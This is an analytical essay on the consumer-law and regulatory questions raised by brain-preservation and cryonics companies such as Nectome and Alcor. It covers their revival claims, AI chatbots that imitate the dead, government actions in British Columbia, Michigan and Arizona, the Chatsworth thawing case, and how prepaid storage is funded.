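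Song argues that synapses do for memory what DNA does for heredity. They change when an animal learns, often doubling or halving in size. Researchers have erased a particular memory by resetting only the synapses that changed when it formed, leaving memories from shortly before and after intact. Surgeons sometimes cool patients to 16°C and stop their circulation. The brain's electrical activity stops, but the patients keep their long-term memories. These memories must therefore be stored in something physical that survives when the activity stops, and Song believes her chemicals hold it in place.

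The comparison with the zoo is imperfect. Scientists had successfully frozen sperm by 1949, so Benirschke had seen stored cells work again after thawing. There is no record of a preserved brain working again, and Song accepts that neuroscience cannot yet do much with what Nectome preserves.

MIT's objection about molecules also still has some force. Song replies that nobody needs to know which molecules matter if the chemicals lock almost all of them in place. That is a good reply if it's true, but "almost all" of the molecules is not "all the information", and the microscope images can't show whether it's true because they confirm only the shape of the synapse. Song says the individual proteins are still present in her rat synapses but are too small to make out at that resolution, so she has to rely on other evidence about the chemistry.

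Other critics doubt that revival would save anyone even if the information survived. João Pedro de Magalhães of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that "even a perfect copy of my mind would still be a different entity". Laboratory tests can't settle that question, and consumer law can be applied without settling it, but it matters to someone who wants to wake up rather than leave a copy behind. Nectome says it will ask clients which methods of revival they accept, and they can refuse any upload that destroys the preserved brain.

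In 2015 the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks called reanimation or simulation "an abjectly false hope", and Donnelly quoted him against Nectome in 2018. This is the harshest criticism but also the least useful here, because Hendricks wrote it before Song won either prize and singled out the frozen tissue that the cryonics industry offered.

Song's conclusion could reasonably be defended as a scientific opinion, but it overstates what the company can prove. Nectome's Borys Wróbel, who led the pig study, was more cautious in the *New Scientist* article that Clark shares, saying "we think we may be able to preserve all the information needed for revival". Song's version, from the same month, omits both "think" and "may", and a regulator would want to know what evidence Song had that Wróbel lacked.

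A seller does not need the stronger claim. Sparks Brain Preservation, the Oregon nonprofit, tells customers that preservation gives them "a potential chance at revival in the future". That wording is vague about the odds, but it does not present an unsettled scientific question as settled.

### What expert opinion can prove

Song quotes twenty papers and textbooks, including the standard textbook *Principles of Neural Science*, to show that her view of memory is mainstream. The quoted researchers repeatedly describe it as "generally accepted" or "widely believed" that memory depends on changes in synapses. The quotations are good evidence that researchers agree on where memories are stored, but not that a chemically fixed brain keeps enough to rebuild the person. Song herself imagines a neuroscientist saying that uploading is a century away and that nobody knows how memory works.

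A survey could ask neuroscientists or physicians directly about the chance of reviving someone from a preserved brain. The answers would have some legal value, because the FTC considers how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable. But if the median respondent gave revival a 30% chance (an invented figure), that would be the middle guess of the people who replied, not a success rate, since no one has been revived. The guess would depend on what respondents had to assume about the delay after death and the quality of the preservation. Physicians may also know little about how brains store memories.

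Such a survey could support the statement that some neuroscientists take revival seriously, but it would be evidence against a claim that the science was settled. It also could not show whether Nectome's staff would reach a customer's brain in time.

### Eon Systems and the uploaded fly

Eon Systems' use of the word "upload" for its simulated fruit fly raised a similar problem. The argument continued in the discussion under *Less Dead* because of Song's ties to the company. One reader thought Eon's announcement was "misleadingly exaggerated" and worried that Nectome's claims might be too.

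According to Song, Eon took an existing computer model of a fly's brain, built from simplified neurons, and gave it a simulated body and surroundings. The surroundings feed visual information to the simulated brain. Software then roughly infers a direction of movement from the brain's activity and pushes the body that way, much as a player steers a character in a video game. Eon did not simulate the neurons in the fly's body because it had no map of them.

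The reader had suspected that Eon used reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, to produce fly-like behavior. Eon's announcement on X had explicitly denied this. Hayworth, who judged Song's prize entries, also criticized the announcement publicly. Song replied that she respected him greatly but that he was treating "a twitter one-liner like it's a scientific paper". Another critic doubted that a simulation of this kind could learn anything, which a useful copy of a mind would have to do.

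Song is right that the model is an interesting result, and she says it reproduces many of the fly's behaviors despite its simplicity. Her defense of the wording is weaker, because consumer law makes no allowance for short advertisements and most people who read that a company has uploaded a fly will picture a complete copy. Adding one word to make it a "partial upload", Song's own phrase, would have avoided most of the trouble.

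Eon's claim carries higher legal stakes if it is used to sell something than if it is only a boast among researchers. In a pitch to investors, or on the website of a preservation company that wants to show how close revival is, it could affect whether somebody pays. If Nectome ever mentions the fly to clients, it would be wise to describe it as Song did in the discussion.

### AI imitations of the dead

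A company can also offer a version of a dead person without preserving tissue, by building a chatbot from their messages, recordings and photographs. In a 2014 book, the futurist and biotech executive Martine Rothblatt argued for "mindclones", conscious software versions of people. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a magazine article, lists their current status as "Available in unconscious formats".

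A company selling digital copies may promise software that talks like a dead person, and a customer can try that on the day of purchase. If it instead promises that the person will in some sense continue, no customer can check the claim.

The first kind of promise falls under the same rule as the claims about DoNotPay's robot lawyer. If a company says its chatbot answers "just as your father would", it needs to have compared the chatbot's answers with the father's. It could hold back 100 of his real replies when building the chatbot, have the chatbot answer the same messages, and ask relatives to pick the real reply from each pair. If they were right about half the time, they could not tell the two apart.

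Even a chatbot that passed this test might invent details, as Rytr's review writer did, and an invented childhood memory or dying wish could hurt a grieving family far more than a fake review hurts a shopper. The seller should tell customers before they pay that the product is an imitation and that some of what it says about the past may be false. Most adults know that a chatbot is not the person it imitates, but recently bereaved customers may be easier to mislead.

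The second promise is riskier when the customer is still alive. Someone who pays to make a chatbot for their grandchildren gets roughly what they expect, but a customer who buys "digital immortality" may expect to survive death, and a seller offering only an unconscious chatbot has no evidence that they will. A notice that the technology is still developing would not help much, because it would suggest that today's product is an early form of survival.

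### Whether regulators have acted

Nectome lost MIT as a research partner in 2018, but MIT's withdrawal was not a legal finding. None of the FTC's main AI cases, including DoNotPay and Cox Media Group, involved a promise to upload a mind or revive a brain, or an AI imitation of a dead person.

That doesn't prove no regulator has ever acted. State attorneys general and foreign authorities bring their own cases, and an investigation that ends without charges may never become public. A lawyer who wants to tell a court that no precedent exists should first search the FTC's list of cases, state attorneys general's announcements and court dockets. The search should cover sellers' names as well as terms such as "cryonics", "brain preservation", "mind uploading" and "digital immortality", since a complaint might describe the product only as a funeral service or a subscription.

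## How governments have regulated cryonics

Governments have acted against cryonics providers several times, usually over whether a provider could lawfully take, treat and store a dead body, and seldom over the promise of revival. British Columbia banned the sale of cryonics services, Michigan applied a law written for cemeteries, and Arizona tried to pass a new law but failed.

| Place | What the state did | What it judged | Result |
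|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Banned the sale of preservation "on the expectation" of revival, 1990 | The promise, but not the evidence for it | Ban still in force in July 2026, though the regulator let one contract go ahead |
| Michigan | Stopped the Cryonics Institute from taking bodies, then licensed it as a cemetery, 2003–2004 | The handling of bodies and money | The institute carried on |
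| Arizona | Considered putting long-term storage under its funeral regulator, 2004 | The handling of bodies | The bill failed |
| England | A court let a mother decide on her daughter's preservation, 2016 | Who controls a body | A provider in the United States preserved the girl |
| France | A court refused to let a family keep a body in a freezer, 2006 | Which ways of dealing with a body are lawful | Only burial or cremation allowed |

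### British Columbia's ban on sales

British Columbia first banned the sale of cryonics in 1990, and nobody seems to know why. Christine Gaspar of the Cryonics Society of Canada told Motherboard that the society's founder, Ben Best, had made calls to find out who wrote the law but never got a clear answer. The ban later became section 57 of the province's *Cemetery and Funeral Services Act* (1996). When the province replaced that law in 2004, legislators kept the ban almost word for word.

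British Columbia's ban on selling cryonics is now section 14 of the *Cremation, Interment and Funeral Services Act* (2004). Nobody may sell, or offer to sell, an arrangement for preserving or storing human remains "on the expectation of the resuscitation of human remains at a future time". The section names cryonics and irradiation but also covers any other method, "by whatever name called", so it would apply to Nectome's chemical fixation as well as Alcor's cooling. It would not apply to a chatbot that imitates a dead person, because the seller preserves no remains.

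Residents may still arrange to be frozen, but Fight Aging!'s *An Example of Continuing Legal Opposition to Cryonics* argues that the law makes it hard to find funeral directors and medical staff who are comfortable helping. It adds that Alberta considered a similar law but did not pass it.

An individual who breaks section 14 faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both, and a corporation faces a fine of up to $100,000. The court can increase the fine by up to three times what it thinks the offender gained. If Archive Co., the imaginary seller of "Revival by 2060", sold one $50,000 archive in Vancouver and the court counted the whole price as gain, the maximum fine would be $250,000. Any company officer who authorized the sale would also be guilty.

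Prosecutors have only two years to bring a charge. But the offense is complete as soon as the company makes its offer, so they don't have to wait until 2060 or prove that revival is impossible.

Read literally, the section gives an honest seller no defense. Archive Co. could break the law by selling even if it had excellent evidence for everything it said about preservation. How honest it can be without breaking the law depends on the meaning of "expectation", which the Act does not define.

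### The Lifespan Society's challenge

The Lifespan Society of British Columbia, an advocacy group founded in 2012, sued the province on July 14, 2015, along with Keegan Macintosh, a former law student who had helped found the group. Macintosh wanted Lifespan to keep a local team ready to start the procedure after his death, as a backup to Alcor's team. The plaintiffs argued that section 14 violated the rights to life, liberty and security of the person in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

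Infotel (2015) and other news outlets reported the filing, but the fullest account of what happened next comes from the plaintiffs' side. *Relief Against British Columbia Anti-Cryonics Law* (Macintosh and Wong, 2018) appeared in a cryonics magazine, and Carrie Wong was Lifespan's executive director during the case. A lawyer relying on the government's position, the court's ruling or the settlement would need the original documents.

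According to Macintosh and Wong, the government replied that section 14 was much narrower than it looked, and applied only if the seller stated or implied that revival was "likely" or otherwise gave the buyer a high expectation of it. On that reading, section 14 works much like ordinary deception law. Archive Co. could not advertise "Revival by 2060", but it could say "Nobody can revive a preserved brain. We will store yours in case that changes."

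The wording partly supports this reading, since people can pay for a chance of something without expecting it to happen. But the section's heading refers to a prohibition on sales "relating to cryonics", with no reference to likelihood. It would also be odd for a law aimed only at exaggeration to single out cryonics and irradiation.

Lifespan's plan should have been legal under the narrow reading. In its notice of claim, which Darpan quoted, Lifespan said it would not "guarantee resuscitation or exaggerate the prospects of resuscitation". But the government would not confirm that the plan was legal, because Lifespan was still only considering it. The government also would not promise to keep interpreting the section the same way.

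The plaintiffs therefore argued in court on March 9, 2016, that their own plan was illegal, while the government's lawyer argued that there was nothing to decide. The judge agreed with the government, holding that the dispute was academic and that he had no facts on which to rule about the meaning of section 14.

Lifespan then set out to break the law. It put some of its grant money into bitcoin, which doubled in price over the following year, and used the proceeds to buy equipment for the first stage of cryopreservation. It also signed a contract with Macintosh and added the contract to the claim. In June 2018, a week before the trial, the government offered a letter from Consumer Protection BC, the agency that enforces section 14.

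The agency wrote that investigating and prosecuting this contract did not fall within its public interest mandate. It relied heavily on how well Macintosh seemed to understand the science and its prospects. It also noted that the province's market was very small and that it had no evidence of anyone targeting vulnerable people. Lifespan accepted the letter and dropped the case.

Macintosh had written a long affidavit a few months earlier, citing research on the preservation of brains and whole organs, and he thinks it was probably the deciding factor. If so, this is a rare case in which a cryonics customer was asked, in effect, to show that he knew what he was buying. The agency did not ask Lifespan to show that revival was plausible.

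The letter carries less legal weight than a court judgment. It concerned one contract with one unusually well-informed buyer, and the agency left open the possibility of reconsidering if the market grew. Lifespan planned to provide only the first response, not decades of storage. A company that wanted to keep bodies in British Columbia would have to deal with section 4 of the same Act, which allows people to dispose of remains only by interment or cremation. The company could argue that storing a body is not disposing of it, but the letter does not settle that question.

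The settlement also left the constitutional question open. *Let It Go*, an article by law students for the Centre for Constitutional Studies, notes that nobody had established that the right to life continues after clinical death. To show a breach of liberty, the plaintiffs also had to prove a link between the ban and the harm, yet Lifespan itself offered only "a possibility of resuscitation". Making more modest promises made Lifespan safer under section 14, but it also made it harder to argue that the ban was depriving anyone of life.

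### Michigan's cemetery license

On August 26, 2003, Michigan ordered the Cryonics Institute, a nonprofit provider near Detroit, to stop accepting bodies. The state had found that the institute was providing mortuary and cemetery services without a license, according to UPI's *State orders cryonics lab to freeze* (2003). The institute did not have to thaw the 50 people already in its tanks. Robert Ettinger, its 84-year-old cofounder, called the order nonsense and said the institute belonged "in a new and different category".

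That month, *Sports Illustrated* had reported claims that staff at Alcor, a cryonics facility in Arizona, had severed and cracked the head of the baseball player Ted Williams. Andrew Metcalf, the Michigan official in charge, told The State News (*Frozen in time*, 2004) that the media had drawn attention to the issue and "then we took action". The state had received no complaints about the Cryonics Institute, which had done nothing new to provoke the state's action.

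Michigan licensed the institute as a cemetery on January 7, 2004. Boing Boing's *Corpsicle vault gets cemetery license* (2004) quotes the state's announcement that the order to stop had been withdrawn, though it wrongly places Williams's remains in Michigan. Under the license, the institute was subject to audits, inspections and financial reporting, and had to set money aside for the future care of the bodies. Licensed funeral homes had to carry out the first steps of the procedure.

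Metcalf mainly worried that people would buy the service and the institute would go bankrupt two years later, leaving nobody to look after them. A cemetery regulator is reasonably well equipped to handle that problem. Michigan's cemetery law, whose full title appears in State of Michigan's *Act No. 289* (2004), covers the sale of cemetery services and the registration and audit of cemeteries.

The cemetery law fit poorly in other ways. David Ettinger, the institute's lawyer, objected that the institute never permanently seals its tanks and has to keep topping them up with liquid nitrogen. Metcalf admitted that the law was just the closest one available.

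Metcalf thought the state's case did not depend on whether revival was possible. An Arizona legislator later quoted him as asking, "What's the difference if you entomb them in a crypt or mausoleum?" If regulators can treat a preserved body as a body in a final resting place, they can inspect the tank and the accounts without assessing the company's marketing claims.

A cemetery inspector's job does not cover some of the promises that matter most to a buyer. Joe Kowalsky, one of the institute's directors, told The State News that if revival became possible, the institute would revive patients in descending order of how much money they had given it. Someone paying the average price of $28,000 might want to know where they would fall in that order, but an inspector has no obvious reason to ask about it.

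The license could even make a sales pitch more persuasive, because a customer who sees "licensed by the State of Michigan" beside a page about revival may assume that the state has checked the science. A cryonics provider could mislead people this way without inventing an official approval, which the stem cell companies in the Georgia case had done. David Hollister, who ran the department, said the license gave the public "additional protections", but these covered only the money and the bodies.

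The institute's staff were content with the outcome and called it "benign regulation", according to Fight Aging!'s *Cryonics Institute Successfully Negotiates Continued Operation*.

### Bodies as gifts to research

Alcor avoided cemetery law by having its members donate their bodies to it under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act. Every American state has adopted some version of this model law, which lets people donate their bodies for transplantation, therapy, research or education. Alcor receives legal custody of the bodies as a research organization.

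When Alcor was based in California, the state's health department challenged this arrangement by refusing to issue the death certificates and permits that Alcor's members needed. As Mohammed recounts, the department argued that cryonics was not a scientific use of a body and that Alcor was neither a cemetery nor an approved recipient of donated remains. Alcor won at trial in 1990 and again on appeal in 1992. The appeal judges said the department could not reasonably fault Alcor for lacking approval when it had never created a way to apply for it.

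In 2010 an Iowa appeals court ruled that Alcor was entitled to have a member's body dug up after his relatives buried him, even though they knew he wanted Alcor to have it. Iowa's version of the law required an "appropriate" recipient for research, and the judges accepted Alcor's nonprofit status and documents about its research as proof that it qualified. They did not need to believe that anyone could revive the man. Alcor defended the case as a matter of principle, saying it was committed to carrying out its members' written wishes.

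Both cases were about who could have the body, so they are little help to a customer complaining about false promises. They may make such a complaint harder to explain, because a person who paid perhaps $200,000 is a customer under consumer law but a donor under the gift law.

### Arizona's failed bill

Alcor moved to Arizona in 1994. In 2003, the reports about Ted Williams prompted officials there to look for an agency that could regulate it. Rudy Thomas, director of the state's Board of Funeral Directors and Embalmers, said "We can't touch them" in Arizona Capitol Times' *Some Officials Want State Regulation Of Cryonics Firm* (2003). The state health department, the county health department and the city of Scottsdale also said they had no authority over Alcor's operations.

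Arizona state representative Bob Stump, whose father had owned a mortuary, introduced House Bill 2637 in February 2004. The original text, the Arizona House of Representatives' *embalmers; funeral establishments; storing remains* (2004), never used the word "cryonics". It would require anyone who stored a dead body, or part of one, for more than five years to have a license or registration from the Funeral Board. Only embalmers and their trainees or assistants would be allowed to store the remains. The board could fine a provider up to $3,000 per violation or revoke its license.

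The clause most dangerous to Alcor, near the end, removed the protection of the anatomical gift law from anyone who charged for storing remains for more than five years. Alcor would have lost its legal basis for receiving its members' bodies.

Alcor objected in a letter to legislators that an embalmer would do the work less well than the skilled neurosurgeon it employed. It said nobody had shown that standards for cryonics existed, or that regulators would have experts who knew them. It added that safety, environmental and fire officials already oversaw its operations. It also accused the Funeral Board of hostility, quoting a *New York Times* report in which Thomas said such companies should be "regulated or deregulated out of business".

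The complaint about hostility was fair. Thomas, the board's director, had also told the Arizona Capitol Times that there was "no difference between cryonics and cremation" because "you're gone forever". He had already judged revival impossible, although the bill did not require the board to decide that question. The complaint about missing standards was weaker, because a regulator can check a consent form or a cremation record without a theory of how revival would work.

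Stump was willing to negotiate. A House committee approved an amended bill 11 to 0 on February 26, and Alcor's representatives went along with it because they expected further changes. The full House debated the bill on March 11. *Arizona House Floor debate on bill to regulate cryonics* (Platt, 2004) provides an unofficial transcript.

Stump promised that the Funeral Board would use "a very light touch". It would check that members had given proper consent, that providers disposed of hazardous waste safely, and that they had the rest of the body cremated after removing a head for preservation. Under his amendments, the board would need a court order to make Alcor open its containers or change its storage methods. The amendments would also delay the start of the law to September 2005.

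Linda Lopez, who led the opposition, said the House was not there "to debate the merits of cryonics". Representative Downing, who supported the bill, questioned those merits. He had met with Alcor that afternoon and looked through the papers it gave him, but found no convincing link to major university research. "There's a fine line between science and just salesmanship," he said. He asked whether Alcor would accept a trial in which one person was frozen and another was not, to see whether it could bring one of them back. Lopez replied that she was not sure the experiment would be applicable. She had argued earlier that doctors in 1940 would not have believed in heart transplants.

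A buyer can learn little from either argument. Alcor had never claimed that it could revive anybody in 2004, so failing Downing's trial would not have disproved its claims. And the success of heart transplants doesn't make every other ambitious procedure likely to work. Downing's request for published evidence was much better, but the bill he supported for that reason would not have made Alcor provide any.

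Cryonics Archive's *Chronology of Attempted 2004 Cryonics Legislation in Arizona* explains that a drafting mistake left out two lines of Stump's amendment that should have deleted most of the original bill. The final House version, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2637* (2004), therefore included both the new limits on the Funeral Board and the old clauses on embalmers and anatomical gifts.

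During the debate, Stump said he agreed with Alcor that losing access to the gift law would put it out of business, and that he was the last person who would want that. On March 15 the House voted 43 to 14 for a version of the bill that removed that access. Stump's office said the error was unintentional and that the Senate would fix it. The bill was withdrawn on April 1, before the Senate had done so, with several disputes unresolved and the session running out.

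Arizona later passed HB 2307, which requires licenses for companies that handle donated bodies (Arizona House of Representatives, *Anatomical gifts; procurement organizations; licensure*, 2016). Mohammed, who misnumbers the bill as HB 2037, reports that legislators exempted Alcor.

### Whether New York and Florida had cryonics laws

In the 2003 article where he said he could not act against Alcor, Thomas also claimed that New York and Florida had "enacted laws regulating the cryonics industry". Stump told the House that Florida had "taken action". But Mohammed searched a database for "cryonics" or "cryopreservation" and found no such state or federal law.

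Both could be partly right. Thomas named no statute, and he may have been thinking of general laws on funerals, cemeteries or donated bodies that officials had applied to cryonics. Mohammed's search would have missed any law that did not use her two search terms, including Michigan's cemetery law and, if it had passed, Arizona's bill.

There seems to be no good evidence that New York or Florida ever had a statute specifically about cryonics, but other laws may still apply to providers there. Before telling a client that a state leaves cryonics unregulated, a lawyer should read its laws on cemeteries, embalming and anatomical gifts, and ask the relevant boards whether they have ever applied those laws to a cryonics provider.

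### England and France

The best-known English case, from 2016, was a dispute between the parents of a 14-year-old girl with terminal cancer, whom the court called JS. She wanted a cryonics provider to preserve her body, and her father objected. The High Court gave her mother the right to decide what happened to the body. The judge stressed that he was settling the parents' dispute, not ruling on whether cryonics was a good idea. JS died soon afterwards, and her body went to the United States for storage.

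The ruling left British providers without specific rules. Mullock and Romanis argue that without proper regulation, cryonics organizations may be able to exploit the dying and the dead.

France restricts the storage itself, while British Columbia forbids the sale of cryonics but leaves residents free to be frozen elsewhere. In the 2006 Martinot case, a family wanted to keep a father's body in a freezer at home. France's highest administrative court held that French law provides for burial and cremation, and that freezing is neither. Nobody had sold the family anything, so the French rule applies even when there is no sale or sales promise.

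### Liberty and vulnerability

Cryonicists argue that adults should be able to decide for themselves whether a small chance of revival is worth their money. Macintosh and Wong describe their long campaign as a defense of people's right to define "a meaningful chance at surviving an otherwise permanent death". Phil Hanson, who opposed the Arizona bill, similarly said that Alcor's customers were paying a lot of money and "probably knew what they were getting into".

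Cryonics also does little obvious harm to anyone else. The California appeal judges did not accept that Alcor endangered public health. Governments rarely interfere when people spend money in the religious hope of life after death. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, suggests that cryonics struggles to win acceptance because it offers an afterlife without religion, and that people give strange religious views more leeway than strange secular ones.

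This is a good case against a ban, especially one that would punish a seller who told the truth. It does not excuse a seller who exaggerates, because a buyer who was misled about the odds has not really chosen to accept them. Macintosh and Wong themselves accept that the state can reasonably regulate cryonics to keep it from harming or misleading consumers.

Those who favor regulation argue that cryonics buyers are vulnerable. Downing told the Arizona House that people are afraid of dying and "easily persuaded". Mohammed argues that cryonics depends on the elderly and terminally ill, and adds that Alcor charges higher dues to people who join when they are older. She concludes that Alcor earns the most from older members. That doesn't follow, since someone who joins at 80 will usually pay for far fewer years than someone who joins at 30. The fact that most customers are old or ill also doesn't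 prove much, because the same is true of hospices.

A dying person has little time to compare offers and cannot come back to complain, so the regulators' own records are hard to interpret. Michigan had received no complaints about the Cryonics Institute, and British Columbia's agency saw no evidence that anyone was targeting vulnerable people. These findings are less reassuring than they would be in most industries, because complaints about cryonics are more likely to come from relatives. In Arizona, the husband of Ted Williams's eldest daughter complained to the attorney general. Relatives may object to losing an inheritance or a funeral even if the customer got what he wanted.

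Mohammed also thinks the FTC's advertising rules are unlikely to reach providers such as Alcor because these providers hardly advertise. This is too pessimistic, since a provider can also deceive people through its website, a tour of the tanks or a conversation with an enthusiastic member acting on its behalf. Alcor's nonprofit status is a more serious obstacle.

British Columbia's 2018 letter comes closest to satisfying both sides, because it lets an informed buyer go ahead and keeps the threat of prosecution for other cases. But it sets a high standard for being informed. Macintosh had been to law school, had spent years reading about cryonics and could cite the research in an affidavit. A provider in the province still has to guess how the agency would view a sale to an 80-year-old who had a few weeks to live and signed after a single meeting.

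## Money taken now for a service decades away

A preservation company can fail its customers by running out of money, even if it is right about its science. This happened in the 1970s, when nine frozen people thawed in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles.

### Chatsworth

The vault belonged to Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California and expected relatives to keep paying for storage. Perry (1992), who has studied the records and talked to most of the people involved, reports that Nelson lowered a capsule holding four bodies into the vault in May 1970. The relatives' money had stopped coming, and Nelson later said he maintained the capsule for another year and a half. Perry concludes that Nelson quietly let the four bodies thaw by about the end of 1971.

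Nelson went on accepting bodies. A second capsule held three people, including an eight-year-old girl he had frozen in January 1972. Around mid-1974, someone found that the capsule had been without liquid nitrogen for "a long interval". Nelson froze a six-year-old boy in October 1974 and a man in 1976, and ended both suspensions in April 1979. Journalists then reportedly forced open the vault and described the stench. Nelson said that it had failed and that "there was no money".

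The children of Clara Dostal had already sued. They had spent more than $2,000 keeping their mother on dry ice while they waited for Nelson to take her, but he never did. Relatives of people in the vault joined the suit, and after a five-week trial the court found Nelson liable for fraud. It also held him and Joseph Klockgether, the mortician who had helped him, liable for intentionally causing emotional distress.

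The awards came to $928,594, according to the newsletter Cryonics (1981). Nelson owed $37,300 to Dostal's daughter and $64,865 to Marie Bowers, whose father was in the first capsule. He also owed $213,214.50 each to Terry and Dennis Harris, whose mother was in the second, and Klockgether owed them another $200,000 each. Klockgether's insurer paid his $400,000. Nelson had no insurance and little wealth. He got out of the judgment by pointing to procedural irregularities and paid only about $18,000 in legal fees. Dostal's daughter and Bowers, who had won awards only against him, therefore seem to have collected nothing.

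The plaintiffs did not have to prove anything about revival, because Nelson had failed to provide the storage itself. A customer today could bring the same kind of case if a provider took money for storage and secretly let the bodies thaw. But Chatsworth also shows that plaintiffs who win a fraud verdict can recover little from someone who has already spent the money.

Nelson's methods were only part of the problem. Perry counts seventeen documented freezings up to 1973, and all but one failed, usually partly because of money. The New York society looked after bodies better than Nelson did, but it also depended on relatives, some of whom stopped paying. It handed the body over before any thawing, which protected the society from lawsuits but didn't help the person who had been frozen.

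### How providers pay for storage now

Today's providers generally charge a lump sum, so that nobody's children have to keep paying.

| Provider | Price in 2026 | Terms that affect the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alcor | $220,000 for a whole body, $80,000 for a head | Includes emergency response, but members also pay dues |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 for a whole body | Excludes emergency response |
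| Sparks | $100,000 for a whole body, $45,000 for a brain | 20% off after two years of paid membership; liquid nitrogen costs extra |
| Nectome | $250,000, or $100,000 in advance until the end of April | Excludes travel, doctors and any funeral |

The Alcor figures come from a discussion on Nectome's newsletter, where one participant cited Alcor's own price page for the whole-body figure.

Most Alcor members pay through life insurance. The insurer carries the risk that the customer dies early, and the policy pays the provider only after the customer's death. But inflation can leave a policy too small. In 1990, Alcor charged $100,000 to preserve a body and $30,000 for a head (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Someone who bought a $30,000 policy that year and never increased it would now be $50,000 short of today's price. Alcor has let long-standing members keep their old funding levels and has mostly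 absorbed the loss, which is generous to them but leaves less money for everyone else.

Sparks Brain Preservation also accepts bequests, trusts and checks, and advises customers to buy more insurance than they need. Any surplus goes into its general operating fund unless the customer asks in writing for it to go elsewhere, such as toward storage or to a spouse.

A cryonics provider has to make part of each customer's payment last for decades. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* describes the usual arrangement, in which each lump sum goes into a common fund and the interest pays for everyone's care. Alcor has two such trusts and aims to pay for storage from their income alone. The Cryonics Institute still charges $28,000, as it did in 2004, although most prices have risen a great deal since then. It keeps costs down with a tiny staff, volunteers and donations, so a buyer should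 ask what would happen if the donations stopped.

### Nectome's $20,000 card

In spring 2026 Nectome also sold a discount card for $20,000. It took 10% off the market price immediately and another 9 percentage points for each year the holder waited. If the price stays at $250,000, a holder would pay, on top of the cost of the card, $225,000 for the service immediately, $112,500 after five years, or nothing after ten.

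| Years after purchase | Discount | Still to pay | Total, including the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $225,000 | $245,000 |
| 5 | 55% | $112,500 | $132,500 |
| 7 | 73% | $67,500 | $87,500 |
| 10 | 100% | $0 | $20,000 |

The $100,000 advance purchase was cheaper for someone likely to need the service within six years. The card is the better deal from the seventh year on, provided Nectome still exists to honor it.

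The company takes on a large obligation in return. Max Harms, a customer who visited Nectome and bought two cards, roughly estimated the cost of a preservation at $80,000 ($50,000 for the procedure and $30,000 for the storage fund). He is an outsider, and the procedure may turn out to be cheaper. If Nectome sold 100 cards (an invented number) and every holder claimed a free preservation in the tenth year, it would have received $2 million and would owe services costing $8 million in today's money.

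If Nectome invested the $2 million at 7% a year after inflation, roughly what American shares have returned over the past half-century, it would have $3.9 million after ten years, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. It would need to earn almost 15% a year to turn each $20,000 into $80,000 in that time.

The longer holders wait to claim, the lower the return Nectome needs. If they were young and claimed after 40 years, a return of 3.5% would be enough. Holders who claim soon after the discount reaches 100% cost the most. Because holders can sell their cards or pass them on, Nectome also can't count on many going unused, as a shop can with gift cards.

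This all assumes that Nectome saves the money. A young company is more likely to spend it on opening for business, and then later customers have to pay for the earlier ones' free preservations. That can work if enough people buy at $250,000. On Harms's figures, each full-price sale leaves $170,000 after direct costs, so about 47 sales would cover the $8 million if the company had no other expenses.

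Nectome has been fairly open about the risk. According to the company, when a newsletter reader said the discount schedule seemed too good to be true, a staff member replied that early supporters were "accepting some risk" by paying before the first center opened. Nectome also limited the number of cards. Both facts are useful, but a buyer still needs to know how many cards the company sold and how much of the money it kept.

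### Whether $30,000 can pay for storage indefinitely

Song plans to set aside 100 times the current yearly cost of storage for each client. Harms's estimate of $30,000 therefore implies a cost of about $300 a year. To pay that forever without spending the original sum, the fund must earn 1% a year after inflation and fees. Even if the fund only kept pace with inflation, it would last 100 years.

This plan is cautious if the cost estimate is right. The next table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong or a crash halves the fund at the start.

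| Yearly cost in today's money | Fund | Real return needed to last forever | How long it lasts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $30,000 | 1% | Indefinitely |
| $600 | $30,000 | 2% | 70 years |
| $300 | $15,000 after a crash | 2% | 70 years |
| $600 | $15,000 after a crash | 4% | 29 years |
| $2,220 | $30,000 | 7.4% | 15 years |

The last row uses Alcor's costs from 2010, as a reader quoted them on Nectome's newsletter. Alcor then spent $620 per person per year on storage, plus $1,600 on everything else it needed to stay in business. Nectome's storage should cost less because it uses ordinary industrial freezers instead of liquid nitrogen. But the freezers don't reduce the other costs, and somebody will still have to pay for staff, insurance and lawyers after Nectome's sales team has gone.

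The cost per client also depends on the number of clients. If ten clients shared a small warehouse that cost $20,000 a year, each client's share would be $2,000. Song's formula would then require a fund of $200,000 per client, twice what advance buyers paid. The $300 figure is plausible only once Nectome has many clients, or if someone else covers the fixed costs until it does.

A cash shortage would be less immediately disastrous for Nectome's preserved clients than it was at Chatsworth. Song says the chemicals keep a body stable for weeks at room temperature, which would give another organization time to collect it. This extra time would not help customers who have paid but are still alive.

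In spring 2026, neither the fund nor the separate nonprofit that would hold the money and the bodies existed. Song's plan to follow Alcor's model is sensible, but advance buyers were relying on Song to carry it out.

### Laws on prepaid funerals and graves

Funeral homes also take money years before they do the work, and most states make them put some or all of it in trust. New York requires the full amount. Oregon, where Nectome and Sparks operate, lets the seller of a fixed-price funeral contract keep 10%. If that rule covered Nectome's card, the company would have to keep $18,000 of every $20,000 in trust until it performed the service. Buyers would be much safer, but Nectome would have only $2,000 per card to spend on getting started.

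It is doubtful that the rule covers the card. Prepaid funeral laws deal with funeral goods and services and the final disposition of a body, while Nectome says it operates under the law on scientific research and stores bodies in the hope that storage will be temporary. The card also doesn't specify whose body Nectome will preserve. A state could still apply the nearest existing law, as Michigan did when it licensed the Cryonics Institute as a cemetery.

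The FTC's Funeral Rule requires funeral providers to give customers itemized prices, including customers who are planning ahead, but it doesn't require them to hold prepayments in trust. The rule applies to businesses that sell both funeral goods and funeral services, so a company that only preserves and stores bodies has a good argument that the rule doesn't apply to it.

Such a company would have a strong reason to make that argument, because the Funeral Rule also forbids providers to claim that their goods or services will delay decomposition "for a long-term or indefinite time". The FTC wrote this with embalming and sealed caskets in mind, but it would also bar a brain-preservation company's central claim, however good the evidence. If the FTC won on this point, it could seek refunds under Section 19, because the Funeral Rule is one of its trade rules.

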